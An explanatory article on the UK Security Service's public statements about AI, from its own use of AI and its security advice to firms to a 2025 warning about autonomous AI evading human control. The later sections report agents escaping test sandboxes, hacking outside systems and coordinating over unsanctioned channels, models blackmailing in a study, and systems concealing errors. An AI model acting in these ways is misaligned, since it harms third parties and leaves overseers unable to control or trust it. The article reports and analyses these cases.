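# MI5 and advanced AI: the UK Security Service's statements on AI threats

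## MI5, its annual threat speech and what it said about AI up to 2024

MI5, formally the Security Service, is the United Kingdom's domestic security and counter-intelligence agency. It works against terrorism, espionage, sabotage and what officials call state threats, which are hostile acts by or for foreign governments, such as cyber-attacks and plots to kill dissidents. The Home Secretary is the minister responsible for it. Sir Ken McCallum, its Director General since April 2020, has spoken publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) since his first months in the job. At first he mainly discussed MI5's own use of AI, but by 2023 he was also discussing its possible use by terrorists and foreign governments. In October 2025 he raised the possibility of AI systems that evade human control, and in October 2026 he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5.

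MI5 has two sister agencies. MI6, also known as the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), gathers intelligence abroad, largely through human sources. GCHQ intercepts and analyses communications and defends the country's computer networks. MI5 works mainly within the UK, but it joins the other two in operations against terrorist groups overseas.

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which is part of MI5, sets the national terrorism threat level on a five-step scale. The level on 1 May 2026 was "severe", the second highest, according to ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026). The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), also part of MI5, gives security advice to businesses, universities and infrastructure operators, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, advises on cyber security. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body outside the three agencies,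 tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

### The annual threat update

MI5 makes most of its public statements about threats in a speech by its Director General, who describes the dangers facing the country to an invited audience, usually at Thames House, the agency's London headquarters. MI5 publishes the text on its website. Although the speech is called annual, it is not given every year. Director General McCallum gave an update in July 2021 and another in November 2022, but none in 2023. He gave the next in October 2024, which The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?* described as the first since 2022.

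These speeches are good evidence of what MI5 considers serious enough to say publicly, and of what it wants. In July 2021 McCallum argued for new laws against foreign spying and interference, and pressed technology companies to give the authorities access, under warrant, to encrypted messages. In 2022 he said that openness helped MI5 to recruit. The speeches are partly advocacy, though that does not make the threats he described untrue.

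The speeches are much weaker evidence of how large a threat is. For example, McCallum said in July 2021 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 29 "late-stage attack plots" over four years. He gave the count as 37 since the start of 2017 in November 2022, and as 43 in October 2024. The count therefore rose by eight in sixteen months and then by six in nearly two years, but readers cannot examine the plots themselves. McCallum did not define "late-stage" in the 2021 or 2022 speech, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the plotters would have gone through with an attack.

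Some of McCallum's claims can be checked against public records. In 2021 he cited the case of Dean Morrice, a Somerset man who had just been sentenced to eighteen years after a conviction for possessing explosives. The public can't check the "at least ten" Iranian threats to kidnap or kill people in Britain that he reported in 2022, because the intelligence behind them remains secret. "We will always keep our methods and techniques confidential," he said in that year's speech, published by MI5 as *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022).

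### AI in McCallum's statements, 2020 to 2024

McCallum had some background in AI before he became Director General. According to the government's profile, *Director General of the Security Service (MI5) Ken McCallum*, he has a mathematics degree from the University of Glasgow and from 2018 spent part of his time on new technology and AI.

His remarks on AI in October 2020 were about finding evidence. When police arrest a terrorism suspect, they may seize several devices holding terabytes of data, and they have at most 14 days to charge or release the person. In that time investigators have to find material that will stand up in court, such as photographs of guns or Islamic State flags. The BBC's *New MI5 chief says UK facing 'nasty mix' of threats* reported that AI picks these out far faster than people can and also helps to translate large amounts of text. Police Professional's *Terrorists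 look for different targets as coronavirus cuts crowds* reported only that AI was "being considered" for this work and for reviewing CCTV, so the two accounts differ on whether it was already in use.

The BBC's version fits better with the trade press reports from when MI5 announced a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. MI5 already used AI for purposes such as identifying dangerous weapons, according to UKAuthority's *MI5 and Alan Turing Institute unveil partnership*. The partnership was meant to keep MI5 up to date with the latest methods. The journalist Brian Sims reported that it would also let the agency contribute more openly to AI development in the UK, and quoted McCallum describing AI as "a vital capability in MI5's toolkit".

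McCallum did not mention AI in his July 2021 threat update. He did discuss several threats that are now commonly discussed alongside AI, including ransomware, online disinformation and more than 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networking sites. He also promised to say more about science and technology, which he thought gave MI5 its edge but also opened "new vulnerabilities in our society". He concluded that none of the threats he had described was "capable of destroying life as we know it in the UK" (MI5, *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021*, 2021), which is a useful baseline for what came later.

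The November 2022 speech, which he gave two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, does not name AI either. He came closest when he said that MI5 was constantly trying to improve how it obtained and analysed data, and gave the Turing partnership as an example. He added that the agency valued data scientists and engineers "just as we do agent runners and investigators", a notable remark because MI5's prestige has always lain with the people who recruit and handle informants. But the remark was about MI5's workforce, and he did not discuss what an adversary might do with the same technology.

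In June 2023 McCallum gave the Bowman lecture at his old university, on mathematics at MI5. The Telegraph's *MI5 use AI to automate search for terrorists watching violent videos* (2023), published that August and apparently drawing on the lecture, gives the best-known example of MI5's own use of AI. It reported that MI5 had deployed machine-learning tools that sift the videos terrorist suspects watch and help to assess how much risk each person poses. The software would do work that had once taken hundreds of officers, and staff would see fewer films of beheadings and torture.

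The newspaper first wrote that the AI predicts whether "people who watch violent videos online" might become dangerous, but later in the article it described these people as existing suspects. Sorting the viewing habits of someone already under investigation is a much smaller step than scoring members of the public. The second description is also more plausible for an agency that needs a warrant for intrusive surveillance.

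#### The California summit, October 2023

McCallum first spoke publicly about AI as a threat on 17 October 2023, at Stanford University in California. The heads of the domestic security services of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) appeared together in public there for the first time, at the invitation of the FBI's director, Christopher Wray. They spoke mainly about the Chinese government's theft of technology, and launched shared security principles for technology companies.

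McCallum's first point about AI followed from that subject: AI was worth stealing. The National's *MI5 chief warns of raised threat of Iranian terror attacks in UK* (2023) quotes him as saying that states that lead in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology "will have the power to shape all our futures". On this view, the danger lies in who owns the technology, and the remedy is for laboratories and start-ups to guard it better.

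He also talked about people misusing AI. Condoleezza Rice, the former US Secretary of State who chaired the discussion, had raised the prospect of someone engineering a pandemic to strike a particular population. Wray answered that criminals could use AI to find software flaws and write code to exploit them, or to imitate a child's voice in a fake kidnapping call. He expected AI to make amateur offenders competent first, and competent ones more dangerous soon after.

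McCallum was vaguer, saying he did not want to "give good ideas to bad people". According to the transcript published by the Hoover Institution (2023), he said that AI could give adversaries, sophisticated or not, "new ideas, new access to dangerous knowledge", and that this might come sooner than people thought. He did not say what knowledge he meant or claim that any group had already gained it.

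He was more specific about deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, audio or video. Counter Terror Business' *MI5 chief warns of emerging AI threat at Five Eyes Summit* quotes him as saying they could cause "all kinds of confusion and dissension and chaos in our societies". He thought the technology had improved enough that people well outside foreign intelligence services might use it to sway public opinion.

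In all of these remarks, the harm depends on a person, whether a thief, a terrorist or a propagandist. None of them covers the possibility that an AI system might itself act outside human oversight.

At the same event McCallum gave his clearest account of how MI5 itself uses AI. The agency lawfully plants small microphones and collects thousands of hours of audio, which officers need quickly and in searchable form. AI scans the recordings, translates them into the language the analysts work in, and picks out passages that might be clues. McCallum said the example was not at the cutting edge.

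As with the seized phones of 2020 and the suspects' videos in the Telegraph report, MI5 has more material than its people can get through, and it uses software to choose what they look at first. This helps with a problem McCallum described in 2021, when he said that every decision to investigate one person is in effect a decision not to investigate another. But an officer may never see a clue the software misses, and McCallum gave the Stanford audience no figures for how often that happens.

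Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's security service, raised a different worry at the same event. He said that if agencies adopted new technology too fast, the public might question their "license to operate". His example was using facial recognition on everyone in the country at any moment, and he stressed that he was not asking for this.

#### The October 2024 speech

A year later McCallum spoke from the Counter Terrorism Operations Centre in London, mainly about terrorism and hostile states. About 75% of MI5's counter-terrorism work concerned Islamist extremism and 25% the extreme right, according to techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024). McCallum added that these labels no longer captured the range of beliefs officers were encountering. Investigations into state threats had risen by 48% in a year. He accused Russia of trying to create "mayhem" on British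 and European streets and described "plot after plot" by Iran.

### Taking MI5's word for it

*Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an editorial in the left-wing daily Morning Star, repeated an old complaint in response to that speech, that the evidence for McCallum's claims about Russia and Iran was "of course, too sensitive to share". It recalled the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war and suggested that he was preparing the public for new conflicts. The editorial offers no evidence for that motive, and its Iraq example concerns MI6. It is harder to dismiss its basic point that outsiders who cannot see the evidence can judge the claims only by the record of the people making them.

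The most damaging recent episode in that record is the case of a woman known as Beth. Her former partner, "Agent X", was a right-wing extremist and an MI5 informant. The BBC planned to report that he had abused her and another woman, and that he had used his MI5 role to terrorise Beth. In early 2022 the government went to court to stop the BBC from naming him. A senior MI5 officer testified that the agency had kept to its usual policy of neither confirming nor denying that anyone is an informant. The testimony was false because in June 2020 MI5's head of communications had told the BBC journalist Daniel de Simone, in a series of conversations, that X was an agent. The court learned this only because de Simone later found his notes and recordings.

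In *HM Attorney General v BBC; R (Beth) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025), the High Court found that MI5 had misled the court, the tribunal hearing Beth's claim, the security-cleared lawyers representing the BBC's interests in secret sessions, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees MI5's use of covert powers. Two inquiries commissioned by MI5 attributed the falsehood to mistakes and found no deliberate deceit. The judges declined to rely on either inquiry because of "serious procedural deficiencies".

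A further investigation, led by the deputy commissioner Sir John Goldring, reached harsher conclusions in July 2026. The officer who had spoken to the BBC knew throughout what he had done and did not report it, and colleagues who also knew let a false account take hold, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). (IPCO is the commissioner's office.)

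By then MI5 had settled Beth's claim "without admission of liability", McCallum said in a statement on 17 March 2026 (MI5, 2026). He apologised for relying on incorrect evidence and for record keeping that "fell well short" of professional standards, and announced a programme to improve it.

In November 2026 the High Court ruled that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026). The court left open the possibility of a criminal prosecution. In *Spies and judges*, the legal commentator David Allen Green found much of the court's reasoning unconvincing, especially the argument that a fine would take money away from fighting terrorism. He doubted that any prosecution would follow.

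MI5's defenders can answer that it keeps its work secret from the public but not from everyone. To bug a suspect's living room, MI5 must persuade a Secretary of State and a senior judge that the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. The commissioner's inspectors examine its files, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints against it, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee scrutinises its work. In his October 2025 speech, McCallum accepted that the courts had "justly criticised" MI5, according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*, and stated his support for independent oversight. After Goldring reported, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen it (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*).

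The Beth case weakens this answer because oversight also failed. IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office* records that the commissioner's inspectors had worked out for themselves that MI5 had broken its neither-confirm-nor-deny policy. An early draft of their report contradicted MI5's evidence to the court. The final version did not, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, because MI5 had given the inspectors false information in between.

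The falsehood in Beth's case is weak evidence that the threat speeches are false, because it protected MI5's position in a lawsuit and reveals little about how carefully the agency's analysts judge a terrorist group or a foreign power. Still, the commissioner and the tribunal check whether MI5 acts lawfully, not whether a Director General's public forecasts are accurate. Outsiders depend on MI5 less for information about AI than for information about Iranian plots, because independent researchers can test whether a commercial model provides dangerous knowledge, and AISI does so for the government. But only the agencies are likely to know whether a particular group is trying to obtain that knowledge.

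## Security advice for AI companies and researchers since 2023

MI5 gives its security advice to outside organisations through NPSA. Companies can judge much of this advice without having to trust secret intelligence. Little of the advice is specific to AI. Most of it concerns foreign states stealing technology, and applies to an AI laboratory much as it does to a battery maker.

The government launched the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) on 13 March 2023 to replace the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which since 2007 had worked mainly on protecting critical infrastructure from terrorism. NPSA continues that work but also advises a much wider group on state threats, including start-ups, universities and event venues, according to the Home Office's *National Protective Security Authority begins work* (2023). At its launch, NPSA said it wanted to reach ten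 times as many "customers" by 2025. Many of these organisations had never had to consider national security, so NPSA gives most of its advice through campaigns and online guides that they can use on their own.

NPSA covers physical and personnel security, including protection against intruders, visitors and employees who might steal or leak. The NCSC covers cyber security, and the UK National Authority for Counter Eavesdropping covers bugging and similar technical threats, according to NPSA's *Contact Us* page. An AI company needs advice from both NPSA and the NCSC, because a trained model is a computer file that an outsider might steal by hacking or an employee might copy.

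NPSA's advice is not binding. In its review of 2023, the trade magazine Professional Security observed that businesses can "shrug off" NPSA's work if budgets are tight. The magazine also said that the secrecy around MI5 would be a problem if NPSA became a regulator and its advice became compulsory.

### Three campaigns against theft and recruitment

McCallum had named AI companies as targets before NPSA existed. In a July 2022 joint address with the FBI's director, which MI5 published, he told people working on AI and other advanced technology that their know-how was probably "of material interest to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Three NPSA campaigns cover ways a foreign state might obtain that know-how.

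The Think Before You Link campaign, which NPSA's predecessor began in 2021, warns about spies who pose as recruiters or consultants on social media. NPSA advises people to examine unfamiliar profiles, report suspicious ones to their employer and remove them from their contacts. It also offers an app that helps users recognise fake profiles. By October 2023 suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, according to City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*. McCallum's 2021 figure for disguised approaches was about half that, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

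The Trusted Research guidance for universities dates from 2019 (Wonkhe, *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration*, 2026) and deals with foreign states that use academic partnerships to obtain technology. It advises academics to find out who a partner is and who backs it, consider whether a foreign army or police force could use the results, check whether export controls apply, and keep sensitive work separate from the shared project.

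Secure Innovation is the campaign most relevant to AI start-ups. NPSA and the NCSC issued an updated version on 17 October 2023, the day of the Stanford summit, with a Quick Start Guide for people with little security expertise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Warn Deep Tech Start-Ups Against Nation-State Threats* (2023). A year later, the NCSC announced that the other Five Eyes countries had adopted the full guidance, previously a UK-only initiative.

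NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation* sets out the guidance's five principles for founders. Founders should learn how hostile states might try to get their technology, and make someone responsible for identifying and reducing the risks. They should build security into their products from the start, choose partners and investors carefully, and adapt their security as the company hires people and enters new markets. NPSA and the NCSC also publish a booklet for investors in young technology companies, because investors can lose money if a rival steals a company's product.

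### Guidance on AI itself

Much of the introduction to NPSA's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in June 2025, covers definitions and the use of AI as a security tool. According to the page, AI can improve physical, personnel and information security "when applied to appropriate tasks". The page also introduces guidance on the risks of using AI.

AI is less prominent elsewhere on the site. In March 2026 the NPSA home page listed eleven groups of threats, including drones, sabotage, and fire and arson, but had no heading for AI or deepfakes. An AI company would have to look under "insider risk" and "intellectual property". NPSA's insider risk programme covers how to prevent, manage and recover from harm by an organisation's own people. That would include an engineer stealing a copy of a model, but the programme is for employers of every kind.

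NPSA lists data centres, which AI companies depend on to train and run their models, among the national infrastructure sectors. Operators of critical infrastructure are among NPSA's "core customers", and a government department decides which sites count as critical.

The NCSC gives more detailed advice on protecting AI models. In November 2023 it published guidelines for secure AI development with the US cyber security agency CISA and other partners. The guidelines cover the whole life of a system, from design to maintenance. The NCSC and its partners ask developers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to make security a priority for company leaders. They also warn that attackers can take a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or reconstruct much of what it does by sending it many queries.

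In a plainer guide for managers whose staff use generative AI, the NCSC warns that these tools can state falsehoods as fact, that they are "often gullible" when asked leading questions, and that attackers can manipulate them by hiding instructions in the text the tools process, a technique called prompt injection.

Nearly all of this advice is about protecting AI from theft or attack. It would do little to stop a company's own customers from using a model to plan an attack. AISI is responsible for testing models for that danger, although better security helps indirectly, because anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

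### A worked example: an investment and a research partnership

Suppose a twelve-person company in Leeds trains AI models to find vehicles in satellite images. A foreign fund offers to buy 30% of it, and a university in the fund's home country proposes a joint research project.

The offer might begin with a LinkedIn message from a stranger. If the founders followed Think Before You Link, they would check that the sender is real and works for the fund before sharing any useful information.

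They would then turn to the Secure Innovation booklet for companies, which NPSA (2023) wrote with the NCSC. Before discussing terms, they would list what a thief would most want: the trained model, the labelled images and the knowledge held by the few engineers who could rebuild the model. One director would take charge of the risk and decide who may see what.

Next, the founders would check who owns the fund, where its money comes from, whether a foreign government could direct it and what information a board seat would give it. Early in the talks, they could share test results with the fund but hold back the code and the model. The concern is realistic. City AM reported that by October 2023 MI5 had seen more than 20 Chinese firms consider or attempt to gain access to sensitive British technology through investment.

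The founders could legally ignore all of this advice, but the sale itself is subject to the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act requires a buyer to notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that works in certain sensitive fields. AI was one of seventeen such fields when the Act took effect in January 2022. The original regulations covered AI only if its purpose was to identify or track objects, people or events, or if it was for advanced robotics or cyber security. That definition includes software that finds vehicles in satellite images, but probably not a chatbot that drafts advertisements. The government has since consulted on revising the list, so the founders would need to check the current text.

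The fund, not the company, has the duty to notify, and a British fund would have the same duty. The fund must wait for approval before completing the purchase. If it doesn't, the purchase is void, and those responsible risk up to five years in prison or a heavy fine. The company therefore has its own reason to make sure the fund complies.

If the fund wanted only 20%, it would not have to notify anyone. Ministers could still examine the purchase for up to five years afterwards if it gave the fund material influence over the company, so a cautious buyer may notify the government voluntarily.

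For the research project, the founders would follow Trusted Research and ask who is ultimately paying, whether the university has military links, and who will own the results. They have no general duty to notify the government of a research partnership, but ministers can examine a deal that gives the partner control over sensitive intellectual property. If export controls cover the technology, the company needs a licence before sending it abroad, even by email.

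### The September 2026 alert to universities

In September 2026, MI5 issued a public warning that centred on who is ultimately paying. It had previously briefed university leaders in private. The heads of MI5 and the NCSC briefed the leaders of 24 universities in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and the government then consulted on how to protect sensitive research and keep universities from depending on foreign investment. In February 2026, MI5 reportedly called in more than 70 vice-chancellors, according to *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank.

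On 30 September 2026 MI5 published an "Espionage Alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), the first it had independently made public. It said the institute had "very strong ties" to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, and existed mainly to fund research that improved the ministry's ability to spy. More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to CGTRI-funded projects. According to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), MI5 named AI as one of the topics, along with cyber security, covert communications and steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary files or objects).

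Some press reports went further than MI5 did. Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) reported that all of the academics had contributed "unknowingly". According to Stan's *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (2026), MI5 claimed that many had acted in good faith and that some may not have known CGTRI was the funder, so others may have known more. It is also unclear from the mention of AI how advanced the AI research was or how useful it was to spies.

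MI5 told universities to immediately review their work with the institute. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to university heads asking them to help staff "end all arrangements" with it, according to ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026).

Publication of the alert also changed the academics' legal position. Under section 3 of the National Security Act 2023, it is an offence to do something that a person knows, or "ought reasonably to know", is likely to help a foreign intelligence service. Before the alert, an academic could plausibly claim not to know about CGTRI's links, but as Wonkhe pointed out, that defence is now much weaker. MI5 also drew attention to section 17, which covers obtaining a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service, and said that anyone who continued with the research should take legal advice.

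China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated". It said it had complained formally to the British government, and urged the intelligence agencies to stop undermining research cooperation between the two countries. Outsiders may be able to check part of MI5's account, because academic papers usually name their funders. They have no similar way to check the more serious claim, that CGTRI is linked to Chinese intelligence.

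The British government still wants some of that cooperation. In November 2025, according to RUSI, it announced a policy of working with China on climate and environment, planetary science and astronomy, health, and agriculture, a list that does not include AI.

### Whether firms and universities follow the advice

There is little public evidence of how widely this advice has been followed. NPSA and the NCSC offer young technology companies an online tool that asks some simple questions and produces a security plan. By October 2024 more than 500 businesses had apparently used it, according to techUK, the technology industry's trade association. That is a small number for a country with thousands of technology start-ups, and it doesn't show how many businesses acted on their plans. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to NPSA, so outsiders cannot use it to request better figures.

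By July 2026 the government was paying part of the cost of professional security reviews for up to 500 early-stage technology organisations, according to NPSA's *Secure Innovation* page. This suggests that start-ups were not buying enough reviews themselves, probably because of the cost.

The CGTRI case suggests that guidance alone was not enough for universities. Trusted Research had been available for seven years when MI5 issued its alert. David Kernohan, Wonkhe's deputy editor, concluded that MI5's usual private conversations with university leaders had not worked well enough. He also thought universities had failed in their due diligence, but noted that the UK has no national database of international research collaborations and that the original source of a foreign partner's money is very hard to trace. An academic could therefore have followed the advice carefully and still missed CGTRI's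 involvement.

MI5 and the NCSC can trace such money better than a university research office can. The Independent reported that after the February 2026 briefing the government announced a £3 million package, which included a secure portal for reporting suspicious approaches and a new advisory service. Divided evenly among the roughly 70 universities at the briefing, the package comes to about £43,000 each, which might pay for one member of staff for a year.

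## The October 2025 warning about autonomous AI and the year that followed

On 16 October 2025, in his annual threat update at Thames House, McCallum spoke for the first time about a danger from AI that did not depend on a person misusing it. The speech came two weeks after a terrorist attack on a synagogue in Manchester, and most of it covered terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. The passage on AI came near the end and takes up about 300 words in Hull & Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), a business association's copy of the full text.

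### What McCallum said about AI

He began with misuse, saying that would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and scouting people or places before an attack. He said states used it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber-attacks.

McCallum said that terrorists "try" to use AI, but he did not say that any had got something useful out of a model. The phrase "weapons research" was more specific than the "dangerous knowledge" he had mentioned at Stanford in 2023. He also did not say how well the election efforts had worked. Earlier in the speech, he had called attempts by Russia-based figures to stir up violence and division online "largely unsuccessful".

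McCallum then described MI5's own use of AI. Its software picks out "the one with a gun in it" from the images officers have collected, much as it reportedly did with seized devices in 2020. It also searches large volumes of suspects' messages for a phrase that reveals an assassination plot. McCallum said his teams used AI "ethically and responsibly", but did not describe any checks on it.

The rest of the passage was new. He said MI5 had spent more than a century outwitting "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries" and now also had to consider "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that "may evade human oversight and control". Specialists call this danger loss of control.

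McCallum hedged the warning. He said that he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering, that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and that he was "on the whole, a tech optimist". He said the public would expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking about the problem already, and finished with "We're on the case."

### Harm without intent

In a few sentences, McCallum argued that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, and that some future systems may act on their own and escape human control. Such a system "may never 'mean' us harm", but it could cause harm anyway. He concluded that it would be reckless for the organisations that protect the country to ignore this possibility, and that they should work out early what defending against it would involve.

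The step about intent is a reply to the common objection that software doesn't want anything and so can't be an enemy. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) to cut the electricity bill, and the agent switches off the fridges that hold the vaccines. The agent endangers patients without any intent to harm them, because its goal was badly specified, it had too much access and nobody was watching it. A House of Lords Library briefing prompted by McCallum's warning calls this misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend or value.

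The briefing also describes two ways people might lose control of an AI system. They may stop supervising it properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, or because they trust it too much. Or the system may actively undermine their control, for example by hiding what it can do during a test. McCallum's word "evade" suggests the second, but he did not say which he meant.

McCallum's conclusion is hard to dispute because it is so modest. Similar reasoning would justify thinking about almost any disaster that nobody can rule out. To decide how much effort this one deserves, MI5 needs some idea of how likely it is. In the same speech, McCallum said MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal Iran-backed plots in a year. Having a few analysts think about AI would barely affect that work, but a large team would take people away from it. McCallum did not say how many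 people he had assigned.

The warning was also unusual for an agency built to find human adversaries. MI5 recruits informants, intercepts messages and follows people, and it relies on suspects having associates, motives and something to lose. Earlier in the speech McCallum tried to deter people from working for Russia by pointing to six recruits serving a combined fifty years in prison, but the threat of prison can't deter a computer program.

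Part of MI5's existing work does apply to autonomous AI, however. An AI agent with a company's passwords and access to its files resembles an employee who might misuse them, and NPSA already advises employers on insider risk. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues cited by the Lords Library, makes the same comparison in its subtitle, which describes language models as possible "insider threats". In the study's experiment, set in a fictional company, AI models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmailing officials and leaking sensitive information.

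McCallum gave no probability or date for the danger, so no later event could have proved him wrong. He also did not describe how a system might escape, and he asked for no new powers, money or laws. He gave figures for other threats in the speech, including 19 late-stage terrorist plots disrupted since the start of 2020 and a 35% rise in a year in the number of people under investigation for state threats. He may have had no comparable figures for AI because there were no cases yet to count.

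### How the press and Parliament took it

Insurance Journal (2025) nonetheless discussed the speech alongside fears of a "Terminator" future. The Independent reported that British spies had begun work on the risk from "rogue" AI, a word McCallum did not use in the speech.

On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron used the warning to argue for regulation when he opened a Lords debate, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces from the official record. He wanted Britain to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil and to champion an international ban. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at every mental task. ControlAI, a campaign group that seeks such a ban, had helped him prepare. His formal question quoted McCallum accurately, but in his speech he left out the words "potential future".

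Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, argued that AI would escape control because people had built systems that nobody was responsible for, could see into or could stop in time, not "because it suddenly becomes clever". Her remedy was ordinary accountability, including the power to inspect and abandon software that the state depends on. The Green peer Baroness Bennett said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI, and that a growing number of experts doubted whether language models could reach it without some physical embodiment. She was more concerned about society's reliance on computers that a power cut could disable.

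Lord Leong, replying for the government, said the warning was about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios". He pointed to AISI, which had tested more than 30 advanced models, and to a fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. He did not commit the government to a law on AI.

Peers continued to refer to the speech. One quoted it on 26 January in a question about superintelligent AI, according to Westminster Brief. In June, another counted the head of MI5 with the Pope and the founders of the AI company Anthropic as people "agitating for action", according to Parallel Parliament. That overstated what McCallum had done in October, when he did not ask the government for anything.

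AI researchers already knew the idea well. According to the Lords Library, experts agreed in late 2025 that existing systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, loss of control would become a serious risk. The *International AI safety report* had found that some systems showed "rudimentary versions" of the abilities involved. AISI reported in December 2025 that some of these abilities were improving.

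The government was also already familiar with the idea. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley declaration, an international statement that mentioned "unintended issues of control", and it later commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to respond to loss-of-control incidents. RAND reported three months before McCallum spoke. In October 2025 it was new for the head of MI5 to treat the subject as part of his job.

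### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. The best-known case involved OpenAI. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote in a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that several of its agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

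Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the government's account of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In each case, people had given agents a task and left them to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. One agent exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels their operators had not intended. Some agents also tried to get real people to take actions the operators had not intended.

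Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

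The absence of concealment matters because McCallum had warned about AI evading oversight as well as control. Operators can trace a reckless agent's actions, but they might not notice an agent that hides what it does. However, in September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment, and some of its systems had concealed errors, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Concealing errors is much less serious than planning to escape human control, but it makes a system harder to supervise.

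### How far the incidents support the warning

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that these cases mark the arrival of rogue AI. All of them arose in environments designed to test or improve what the models could do, and in some the testers had deliberately reduced the safeguards. AISI had intentionally given its agents internet access. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Narayan said that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He described no case in which people tried to shut an agent down and failed.

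Anthropic's cases in particular resemble a security tester who agrees to break into a mock office and is given a real office's address by mistake. Whoever wrote down the address bears much of the blame. But a careful tester would realize from the family photographs on the desks that the office was real and stop, whereas Anthropic's models carried on despite comparable evidence.

The incidents best fit Baroness Kidron's account, because people had set up the tests badly and were not watching closely enough. They do little to support Lord Fairfax's fears about superintelligence, since none of them requires an AI that wants freedom or power. They also don't settle Baroness Bennett's doubts about human-level AI, because the agents broke into real systems whether or not they had reached that level.

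These events also support McCallum's central claim that AI can cause harm without meaning to. In October 2025 he spoke of "potential future risks" and "the years ahead", yet agents were getting past technical controls within ten months. He deserves limited credit for foresight, since he predicted nothing specific, but the events weakened the objection that the subject belonged only in films.

According to Narayan's statement, the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions, so compliance alone had not protected them. The agents are also improving quickly. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, more than a fivefold increase in a year, and most recent models were well ahead of that trend. Better security would have stopped the agents of summer 2026, but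 developers may need to keep strengthening it to contain later ones.

AISI's incident was awkward for the government because McCallum had named the institute as one of the organisations thinking about this danger. AISI stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. Narayan said it was now tightening its limits on internet access and monitoring its tests in real time. The government committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In his statement, Narayan gave tasks to AISI and the NCSC but did not mention MI5.

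### OpenAI's evidence to MPs

On 13 October 2026, the day of McCallum's next annual speech, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned AI companies about their safety. Its first witnesses were former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who said they had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A former OpenAI researcher told the MPs that an Anthropic employee put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5%, as Koopman (2026) reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. That figure is one person's estimate, reported second-hand, and the summer's incidents offer no obvious way to test it.

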